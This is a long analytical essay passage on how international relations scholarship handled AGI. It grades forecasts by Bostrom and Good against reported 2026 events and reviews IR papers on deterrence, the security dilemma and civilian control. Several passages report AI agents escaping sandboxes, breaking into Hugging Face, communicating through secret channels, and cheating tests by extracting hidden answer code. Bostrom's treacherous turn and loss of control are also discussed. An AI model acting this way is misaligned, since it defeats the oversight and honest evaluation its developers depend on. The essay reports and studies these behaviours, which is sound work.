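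Two cases cannot show how often the discipline judges new technologies correctly. Even two clear successes would be weak evidence, because a field that was right only half the time would get both right a quarter of the time. These cases are also unusually famous, and readers remember Brodie and Schelling partly because their work proved useful, while they have forgotten many of their contemporaries.

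Comparing AGI scholarship with early work on nuclear strategy is particularly generous to the AGI scholarship. Brodie knew how much of a city one bomb destroyed, and he could leave the physics to physicists. An author writing about AGI has to assume how capable the machine is and how quickly rivals could copy it, and changing either assumption may reverse the conclusion.

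## Which AGI claims has AI progress borne out so far?

People who wrote about AGI before 2023 had to guess how capable machines would become, and how soon. Readers in late 2026 can check some of those guesses. A fair check leaves out anything written later, because rapid progress was much easier to predict after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022.

Most of the claims in the table come from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which quotes the oldest one. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Michael Horowitz in 2018 and Carayannis and Draper in 2022 made some of the same claims in writing about war and peace.

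| Claim | Who made it, and when | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI capabilities would rise fast | Bostrom in 2014, on the game of Go | Borne out, and faster than he expected, mainly on tasks that a computer can mark |
| AGI would arrive by a stated date | Experts in surveys that Bostrom reported in 2014, with even odds by 2040 | Too early to grade, though older forecasts failed |
| AI would speed up AI research | Good in 1965 | Partly borne out at one company, with no runaway growth so far |
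| AI systems would act outside their instructions | Bostrom in 2014 | Borne out, but without the long concealment he feared |
| States would treat AI as a strategic contest | Bostrom in 2014 | Borne out, though it was an easy prediction |
| The first to reach AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage | Bostrom in 2014, Horowitz in 2018 | Untested |
| Humans would lose control | Bostrom in 2014, Carayannis and Draper in 2022 | Has not happened, and nobody has built the machine they had in mind |

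### Rising scores

Bostrom noted that Go programs had reached a strong amateur level by 2012 and were gaining about one rank a year, so they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo took about half that time, beating the world's top-ranked player in 2017.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks more general progress. Its main measure, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the 50% time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that typically take a skilled person four hours, however long the model itself takes.

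METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025, compared with 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May METR rated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, but warned that METR's test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In June METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated so often that the result depended on how the testers counted the cheating.

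Mathematics scores rose as steeply. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI, rose from about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, scored by OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Epoch corrected and shortened the set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but corrections alone could hardly explain so large a rise.

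On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with an internal version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof.

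Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, pointed out that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. He called the proof the result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

A single success can mislead, though. Bostrom recalled that experts in the 1950s thought a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human thought, but engineers then won with a program that could only play chess. Claude is much more general than a chess program, so the comparison is limited. But Alpöge steered it towards the promising approach, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for that month's other discoveries in mathematics and physics.

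### Work that a computer cannot mark

A machine can check results in Go, coding and formal proofs, which helps developers train models by trial and error and helps testers score them. Much professional work has no such check, and the evidence of AI progress there is weaker.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

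GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, gives AI agents realistic tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, with up to eight hours for each task. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reported in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores by blocking work in cybersecurity and biology. The 14 start-ups that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they may benefit if models appear to need more of it.

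The writer Ramez Naam thinks the famous AI charts mislead people about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used data that OpenAI and Google released about their own employees' use of AI. The length of real work tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable figures.

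These results make one older claim hard to judge. Bostrom reported that many researchers thought a machine that understood language as well as an adult could probably already do everything else human intelligence can do, or would be very close to it. Models now discuss almost any subject fluently but still fail most of the GDPx tasks. Either that view was wrong or fluent models do not understand language as well as an adult does, and there is no agreed test to determine which.

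### Faster AI research

Good expected AI to speed up its own development, and METR has found evidence of this at Anthropic. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to interviews and to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They considered this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. If so, without AI Anthropic would have improved its models only about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

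This superseded Anthropic's September finding of no sustained doubling in its research pace. That month, METR had also made a preliminary check of Claude Opus 5.5, based partly on ten business days of testing. Estimates of the speed-up then rose from at least 1.5 times to 1.7 and then 1.9 within about six weeks. METR attributed the last increase to its use of data from models that Anthropic had not yet released, so the rise does not mean that research sped up that much in six weeks.

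The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to censor confidential information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the gain. It added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

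A doubling of speed is also much less than an intelligence explosion. If a new generation of models used to take 12 months, a single doubling cuts that to six, and progress is then steady again. In Good's explosion the time keeps shrinking. If it halved each time, to six months, then three, then six weeks, any number of generations would fit into 24 months. METR has measured a speed-up of the first kind, and nobody yet knows whether it will continue. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions are still a small part of the work.

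Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and had no confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the obstacles from the public version.

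### Rule-breaking and loss of control

Besides mistakes, Bostrom worried about what he called the treacherous turn. In a book passage reprinted online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he described researchers who test an AI in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no access to the outside world. The AI behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so the researchers let it out. Once it is strong enough, it pursues its own goals without warning.

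The 2026 incidents looked different because they began during tests. METR concluded in August that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. The historian Timothy Garton Ash wrote in *History of the Present (three weeks ending 23 August 2026)* that agents from Anthropic and Meta had also escaped their sandboxes and hacked into outside systems. On GDPx, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

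More capable models did not always behave better. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

This is closer to another danger in the same passage, a system that finds an unforeseen way to reach the goal it was given. Bostrom's example was a machine told to make its sponsor happy, which eventually puts electrodes in the sponsor's brain. A model that steals the answer to a test it has to pass is doing a harmless version of the same thing. The incidents support his claim that systems will depart from what their makers intended. They provide little evidence about the treacherous turn, because an AI that successfully hid its intentions would leave no incident to report.

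AI developments also fall far short of a loss of control. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), published when the book of that name came out, summarized the book's argument by comparing people's position under a superintelligence to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. Carayannis and Draper thought that a superintelligence would almost inevitably become independent. So far people have kept the power to stop AI systems, and OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, cited in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, current systems are not good enough at what escaping control would require, such as evading monitoring and resisting shutdown. Carayannis and Draper, however, were writing about a much more capable system.

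### Rivalry between states

The treacherous-turn story mentions in passing that governments would see machine intelligence as key to economic competitiveness and military security, and they do. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them an AI dialogue. The prediction was safe because states compete over most technologies with military uses. A government can also join such talks without believing that superintelligence is close.

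The older writers paid less attention to companies. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the roughly $3.3 billion that Washington put into non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Garton Ash compares the situation to ten rival Manhattan Projects, each run by a company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though the American military was using Claude in its operations in Iran.

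No state or company has a decisive strategic advantage. The leading projects now look close together. On GDPx, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta scored between 9% and 12%. But the published scores leave out companies' unreleased models.

Current scores are also a poor guide to what would happen if AI took over its own development. Segal argues that if advanced models can rapidly improve themselves and building them still takes enormous amounts of energy, computing power and money, countries that are behind may never catch up. The claim about decisive advantage therefore depends partly on the intelligence explosion Good described, which has not happened.

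### Has AGI arrived?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that people might look back on the model as the moment AGI was created. Much of the argument about this claim concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments in which a player must work out what to do. People could solve all of them, but the best models scored below 1% when the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March.

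Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Astra scored 99.9%, but with a harness (the software that connects a model to a test) that rival developers could not use. On the foundation's standard harness, it scored 62.7%. Even the lower score is a very large rise in six months, and the foundation's president called Astra a "meaningful step change". But the foundation cautioned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out most of the real world's complexity.

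Forecasts of when AGI will come differ by decades. In the surveys that Bostrom reported, experts gave a 10% chance that a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person would exist by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. No such machine existed in 2022, which was the more likely outcome under the experts' forecast. Bostrom thought the experts had given too little weight to later dates. He also noted, as O'Sullivan later did, that forecasters had kept pushing the date back since the 1940s.

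The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050, or 2047 among "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of prediction. Under its demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel put the chance that most of its members would agree it had at 80%. Because 2050 is the median, half of that 80% falls by then, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

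That panel answered before Astra and the Riemann proof. The institute itself has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Others expect AGI, or more, much sooner:

- Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, called 2027 their single most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later.
- Segal reports that many leaders of AI companies think superintelligence could come within three to five years if models keep improving with scale.
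- Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for Defense One that experts think it may come as soon as 2027.
- Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that superintelligence "is arriving", as Raj (2026) reported in *Superintelligence is arriving*. In his view models no longer lack intelligence, and what remains is specialist know-how, practical infrastructure and experimentation.

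Wang has a stake in the claim, and the GDPx results suggest a large gap in know-how. Still, someone who accepts the Riemann proof as evidence of great intelligence can believe him about mathematics and doubt him about law.

### From capabilities to world politics

Suppose that in 2018 a reader gave a 30% chance that AI would be able to do original research within ten years, and a 20% chance that, if it could, the first state to have it would dominate the others. The chance of both was 6%. If AI then does original research, the chance of both rises to 20%, and a sceptic should admit that the whole forecast has become more than three times as likely. But the 20% estimate itself has not changed, because nothing has yet tested whether having such AI would let a state dominate the others.

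That step depends on the conditions Lindsay listed, such as whether rivals copy the system, and test scores don't measure those conditions. The debate about cyberwar had the same gap. Hackers did cut off electricity in Ukraine, but Russia still sent an army.

A forecaster who was right about machines might deserve more trust about states if the same reasoning produced both forecasts. The evidence of rule-breaking by AI systems supports Bostrom's argument that machines can reach a goal in unforeseen ways. That evidence gives no extra support to his argument that one project could pull far ahead of its competitors, which depends on how fast the competitors can catch up.

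Better evidence would be a state using its AI lead to make a rival give way. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. Sixteen months later the two were negotiating a dialogue, and no public evidence suggests that the American lead had forced China into it. This is weak evidence against the idea that a large lead in today's AI brings domination, but it doesn't show what a lead in AGI would do.

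If nobody has built AGI by 2075, the experts who gave it a 90% chance by then will have been badly wrong about the date. The political claim will still be open, because scholars will not know what a state could do with AGI.

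## Was the discipline left unprepared?

Nobody can know what a state would do with AGI before AGI exists, but a discipline can still prepare for the question. Critics who say that the journals left IR unprepared seldom explain what they mean by the word. Readers can check three things:

- whether IR scholars had published theory that someone could apply to AGI, even if they wrote it about something else;
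- whether the field had people who knew enough about both AI and world politics to apply it;
- whether those people had useful advice to give when governments asked.

A field can be prepared in some ways and not in others. Decades of work on nuclear deterrence won't help a minister much if none of the people who know it follow AI closely enough to say which parts still apply. A fair test also needs a deadline, and 2025 is a reasonable one because by then RAND, which does much of its research for the US government, was commissioning papers on the race for AGI.

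### The case for a blind spot

Critics can argue that the discipline was left unprepared without showing that AGI is close. They can say that IR scholars had the idea early, since Horowitz and Sears both raised it before 2020, that the consequences of being wrong could be enormous, and that a few scholars would have been enough to study it.

The former *Security Studies* editor who saw almost nobody in the field asking about threats to all of humanity made roughly this argument in autumn 2026, writing that even a tiny chance of so large a loss deserves some study. The editor also argued that AI executives' warnings are already changing international politics, whether or not superintelligence arrives. China's state security minister, for example, had just written that American AI endangered Chinese infrastructure.

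The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noticed a similar gap. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) says that, amid the debate about AGI, the question of how the technology would affect competition between the United States and China has had "comparatively less rigorous attention." CNAS assumed that AGI was imminent or already existed, and described five ways it could shift power between the two countries: faster economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and knock-on political effects. It concluded that building AGI would not be enough for a state to dominate, because the state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and influence.

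CNAS's remark about attention is only a judgment, and think tanks have a reason to say that their reports fill gaps. RAND had also published a collection on nearly the same subject 11 months earlier. But CNAS was probably right that the subject had received little rigorous work compared with how much people talked about it.

AI companies have also begun to write about international security. For *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI interviewed senior national security leaders. None was confident they could predict how AI would change the field, and Pruet and colleagues concluded that the national security community had no consensus on what preserving peace would require once AI became powerful. They compared the situation to the early Cold War, when adapting to new weapons took decades and required new disciplines.

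Pruet and colleagues' reading list is better evidence for the critics than the interviews. To show the range of opinion, they named six recent and widely cited works: two RAND studies, a popular book by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the last three self-published online. None was an article in an IR journal. Six works are a small sample, and one of the RAND studies was the collection that included papers by IR scholars. Still, people at a leading AI company who wanted to understand world politics found what they needed mostly outside the discipline's journals.

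The critics can also fairly object to OpenAI's role. Its staff chose which uncertainties mattered most, such as whether computing power would become a decisive national resource, and the company would benefit if governments decided that it would.

### What IR scholars wrote when someone asked

The best evidence against the critics is that IR scholars wrote about AGI when they were asked to. RAND and Perry World House commissioned five papers for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which Horowitz co-edited. The contributors were Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, several of them IR scholars.

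James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, considered whether AGI would give one state a decisive strategic advantage. He started from Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of the United States', but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. A country made vastly richer by AGI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

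Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength count. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may outbid a stronger opponent.

To change this, AGI would have to let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. A surprise attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. As an illustration, if the plan had 1,000 independent steps that all had to work, and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the plan would have a 37% chance of success. Even if each step were 99.99% reliable, the plan would fail nearly one time in ten.

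Fearon thinks defence would be no easier, because the rival could add decoys or smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country. He also passes on a suggestion that, if AGI meant submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could move its missile submarines into Lake Superior, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters.

That suggestion bears on the main example that Pruet and colleagues gave five months later. They asked readers to suppose that AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. Ten years of work would then bring a century's progress, and by 2040 new American submarines could face sensors that nobody had planned for. This is a serious worry, but whether it would upset the nuclear balance depends on what the threatened navy would do next, the sort of question that deterrence scholars have been asking since the 1950s.

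Fearon's paper therefore adds a list of what AGI would have to do before it could give one state dominance over a nuclear-armed rival, and engineers and intelligence agencies can look for progress on each item. His argument is weaker where it depends on him not seeing how a machine could overcome an obstacle, since a superintelligence might find a way he missed. He partly answers this objection by relying on limits that apply to any intelligence, such as the laws of physics and the impossibility of predicting a general's private coin toss.

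The argument also applies only to states whose nuclear weapons could survive an attack, and Fearon concedes that it would fail if a machine were capable of mass mind control. He thinks the more likely danger is that AGI will help small groups make biological weapons or spread distrust. He writes that he has no considered views on the threat from AI systems with their own agency.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, starts from the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analysed in the journal *World Politics* in 1978. She argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, while each state is guessing how far its rivals have got. Governments can count missiles, but much of the progress in AI is hidden in private code and data. If a government can't tell whether a rival is about to pull ahead, it may assume the worst and act first. Kreps concludes that developing AGI quickly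 and in view of rivals could be safer than developing it slowly and in secret. She also thinks states could use AGI to forecast how a crisis might escalate, and so avoid misreading each other.

Kreps adds a reason to doubt that slower development is always safer, and she points out that governments could measure how much they can see of each other's progress. Her conclusion depends on that visibility, but she simply assumes a moderate amount of it. She admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Later developments make her assumption look optimistic. In 2026, Anthropic let METR study its research but kept much of METR's evidence private.

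Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed is the danger, because companies and states in a race will neglect safety. He cites companies releasing models after days or weeks of outside testing, when two years earlier they had sometimes waited many months. A reader could accept both arguments and conclude that fast development is safer only if rivals can check that nobody is neglecting safety.

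Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, shows how a scholar can contribute without forecasting the technology. He says he isn't equipped to judge how likely AGI is, and asks only what would follow from it. In one argument, drawn from game theory, a general tosses a coin to decide whether to attack in the north or the south, and a defender who can block only one side will guess right half the time, however intelligent they are. Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would often lose battles and that the first state to have AGI would gain less than people expect.

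He also recalls that the United States had overwhelming force in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the governments it wanted. A reviewer might have questioned his claim that AGI would have no reliable way into computers that are cut off from the internet. Stuxnet got into an Iranian nuclear plant whose computers were cut off in this way, probably on a USB drive. This shows that isolation can fail, though one success doesn't make the method reliable.

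The journals had published some of the groundwork for this advice. In 2023, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for the RAND collection, explained in *International Organization* how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation between states. In their RAND paper, they argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly because the civilian and military versions are so alike that inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets to verify a treaty. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that would make military AI easy to recognize, for example by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks. A search of *International Organization* for "AGI" would probably miss the 2023 article, although its argument was relevant.

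So the field had useful theory by 2025, but its specialists may have been too reassured by it. Henry and Shattuck's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* reports on an October 2025 conference at Perry World House, where experts recommended fitting AGI into existing strategic frameworks instead of inventing new theories. That works well for questions about states with better weapons. But Bode had already found that strategic studies tends to treat AI as one more source of state power, which is a poor starting point if the AI might act for itself.

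### A theory for controlling powerful agents

The former *Security Studies* editor doubts that nuclear deterrence theory can be extended to an AI system that escapes human control. Deterrence works because each side can hurt something that the other values. Nuclear weapons put every country's population at risk, but a rogue AI has no cities or people to lose. A threat to switch it off works only if the system expects the punishment and cares about its own survival. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently did not expect punishment. An AI that can copy itself to another server may also lose little if one copy is shut down.

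The editor finds a better match in research on civil-military relations, or how governments control their armies. A government needs an army strong enough to defend the country, but that army could also overthrow the government. The developers of a very capable AI face a similar problem, because the abilities that make it useful would also make its disobedience dangerous.

Peter Feaver's book *Armed Servants* treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another to do a job and can't fully observe how it is done. Feaver argues that soldiers obey partly because they expect their superiors to catch and punish them if they don't. Dictators who fear a coup also promote loyal officers over competent ones, divide the chain of command and stop units from sharing information. These measures make a coup harder but the army worse at fighting. The editor compares them to AI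 safety measures such as sandboxes, which limit what a model can do.

The editor also cites Samuel Huntington's argument that governments must continually work to maintain civilian control of the military. The editor thinks AI developers should likewise treat alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as a continuing task that no technical breakthrough will complete.

The editor's own doubts about deterrence weaken the comparison. If threats of punishment don't work on an AI, part of Feaver's explanation of obedience doesn't apply to it. Monitoring and limits on what the system can do remain, so the dictators' methods are a closer match than Feaver's theory. Even those may fail, because one of them is keeping units from talking to each other, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack communicated through secret channels. An army also contains thousands of people with different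 loyalties, some of whom may refuse to join a coup, while many copies of one model might all go wrong in the same way.

Scholars can work on these problems, and none of them makes the comparison useless. Huntington and Feaver had published their books more than 20 years before the Hugging Face attack, so the theory was available, but the field had few people who would think to apply it.

### Who knows both subjects

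Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president who had helped the Pentagon set up its AI office, described the shortage of people who understand both AI and national security in a 2025 interview published by RAND. He said that technologists who warn about AI are "a little out of their depth" on national security, and that many people in national security weren't up to speed on where the technology might be going. This was his impression, but he had worked with both groups. Each group had therefore neglected the other's subject, and it would be unfair to blame only the IR journals. Mitre wrote RAND's paper on the security problems of AGI with an engineer, Joel Predd, and this kind of collaboration is one way to deal with the shortage.

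The profession's main American body was slow to organize. The American Political Science Association (APSA) created a task force on AI in autumn 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared (APSA 2026). The task force is writing a book with more than 50 contributors, due in January 2027. Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* explains that the editors released draft chapters early because the subject was changing so fast.

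Even then, AGI was not a prominent topic. The abstract of the draft chapter on security, *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security* (2026), covers chips, data centres, battlefield uses and export controls, but doesn't mention AGI. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology, not a single new weapon, and argues that rivalry increasingly depends on control of AI's physical and organizational foundations. A specialist could defend that emphasis, since governments are competing over chips now.

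The date of the task force makes the discipline look slower to respond than it was. APSA's *International Politics of AI* invited scholars to an online workshop in April 2025 on extending IR theory to AI, including the prospect of arms races and war between great powers. Persily and Tucker, who edited the new volume, also edited one on social media and democracy. It came out in 2020, about four years after Russia's campaign around the 2016 American election. By that standard, political scientists responded faster to AI than to social media.

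A survey of IR scholars could show how many of them study AI. The obvious candidate is the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, an American university. TRIP has surveyed IR scholars about their teaching, research and policy work since 2004, according to its *Faculty Survey Methodology*, and it also runs short polls on current events.

Peterson, Powers and Tierney asked 726 American scholars about tariffs, Ukraine, Taiwan, foreign aid and the withdrawal from the World Health Organization, but not about AI (*TRIP Snap Poll 22 Report*, 2025). Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues polled 949 scholars in March 2026, and their questions on current events were all about the war with Iran (*TRIP Snap Poll 24 Report*, 2026). They also asked respondents to pick their main research area from a list that included global health (chosen by six people)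 and religion (nine) but not technology. Anyone working mainly on AI had to choose something like international security (240) or "other" (66).

Two polls from 2024 also focused on other subjects, including Gaza, trade and the presidential election. TRIP designs these polls around current crises, so leaving out AI doesn't mean scholars were uninterested, and other polls in the series may have asked about it. But these two don't show how many IR scholars work on AI, let alone AGI. The claim that the field lacked trained people rests on the impressions of insiders such as Mitre and on how little the field published.

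### Would earlier articles have changed a decision?

Suppose IR journals had published 20 good articles on AGI between 2018 and 2023. For these to have changed a government's decision, officials or their advisers would have had to come across the arguments in time, not already know them from another source, and be open to persuasion. Nobody has identified a decision that clearly meets these conditions.

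The proposal for a crash programme to build AGI is one of the better candidates for a case where earlier journal work might have helped. Mitre mentions calls for the US government to launch something like the Manhattan Project, and warns that this might push China to race as well. Fearon weakens the case for a crash programme by arguing that a nuclear-armed United States would not be open to conquest if it came second, but he published this only in September 2025, after the calls had begun. An earlier article might have given sceptical officials a better reply, though anyone who knew deterrence theory could have given the same one. Supporters of the programme may also have cared about economic leadership, which Fearon's argument does not cover.

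Scholars may influence governments more through people and meetings than through articles. Henry and Shattuck say conversations at Perry World House led to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US government has promoted to other countries. Perry World House is describing its own influence, so the claim needs independent support. It's plausible, though, because Horowitz wrote about military AI as an academic and later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon. If journals had published more on AGI, the most useful effect might have been to persuade a few graduate students that they could make a career of studying it.

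Governments have people who take AGI seriously. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Their median best guess was that AGI would arrive by 2032, and the median respondent was 90% confident that it would arrive by 2040. A third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 in which AI killed at least 10 million people.

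Of the respondents, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, which probably makes them likelier than typical officials to expect AGI soon. Their median date is 18 years earlier than that of the expert panel the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the same spring, although the two surveys may have defined AGI differently. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project. The survey is good evidence that some experienced people in and around the US government expect AGI soon, but not that the government as a whole does.

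The survey's presentation also included some hype. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Mariami Tkeshelashvili, one of the researchers, as saying that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Only a third of them expected this. A journal reviewer who saw the results would probably have caught the mistake.

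The respondents thought the biggest gaps in America's defences were institutional, such as slow responses, outdated legal frameworks and poor coordination. These complaints do not suggest that they were waiting for IR theory. Pruet and colleagues interviewed someone who said that officials had a "visceral belief gap", not a shortage of information, and they recommend letting decision-makers experiment with AI themselves. More articles would have done little about either problem. The lack of preparation also went well beyond universities. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, Brandt and Segal report that foreign policy experts agreed on little except that nobody is ready to govern the AI that could be coming.

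Loss of control worried many of the practitioners. It was the problem where scholars could have helped most, but IR scholars had least to offer on it in 2025. Fearon had no considered view of it. Karl Mueller of RAND, who wrote about deterring attacks on AI projects for the same collection, set aside the possibility that AI might start wars by itself as unlikely in the near term. The warning that nobody yet knows how to control these systems reliably came from Brundage, whose background was in AI policy.

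Loss of control over AI raises questions that IR scholars are well placed to study. If an American company's AI escaped and shut down hospitals in China, Beijing would have to decide whether this was an accident, negligence or an attack disguised as an accident, and Washington would have to persuade Beijing that it had not ordered it. Scholars have for decades studied how states assign blame and signal their intentions, and they could have begun work on this problem without knowing when, or whether, anyone would build AGI.

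## What standards of evidence would have served the discipline better?

Even if IR scholars had sent journals more work on AGI, editors would still have had to separate the good papers from the bad. A hypothetical example suggests that they needed neither the stricter filter that people who fear hype usually want nor the looser one that people who fear a blind spot want.

Suppose a journal receives 100 manuscripts on AGI, 10 of them sound. With a strict filter, it prints two sound papers and one unsound one. With a loose filter, it prints eight sound papers and 30 unsound ones. If missing a sound paper does c times as much harm as printing an unsound one, the total harm is 8c + 1 under the strict filter and 2c + 30 under the loose one. These totals are equal when c is about 4.8, so an editor should prefer the loose filter only if they put c above that.

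Nobody knows the value of c. It may be high for a neglected subject, where the missed paper might have been the only one on its question. It may be low for a journal that ministers read, because a government could act on an unsound paper.

Suppose a third filter lets through seven sound papers and five unsound ones, for a loss of 3c + 5. Its loss is lower than the strict filter's when c is above 0.8 and lower than the loose filter's when c is below 25.

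| Filter | Sound papers printed | Unsound papers printed | Cost if c = 1 | Cost if c = 5 | Cost if c = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 2 | 1 | 9 | 41 | 81 |
| Loose | 8 | 30 | 32 | 40 | 50 |
| More accurate | 7 | 5 | 8 | 20 | 35 |

An editor with the third filter hardly needs to settle the argument about c. Telling good papers from bad matters more than being lenient.

Nobody has tested whether the standards below would make reviewers that accurate. They would not help with papers that nobody writes, though authors who expect rejection might write them if they knew what a journal required.

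### What the argument should contain

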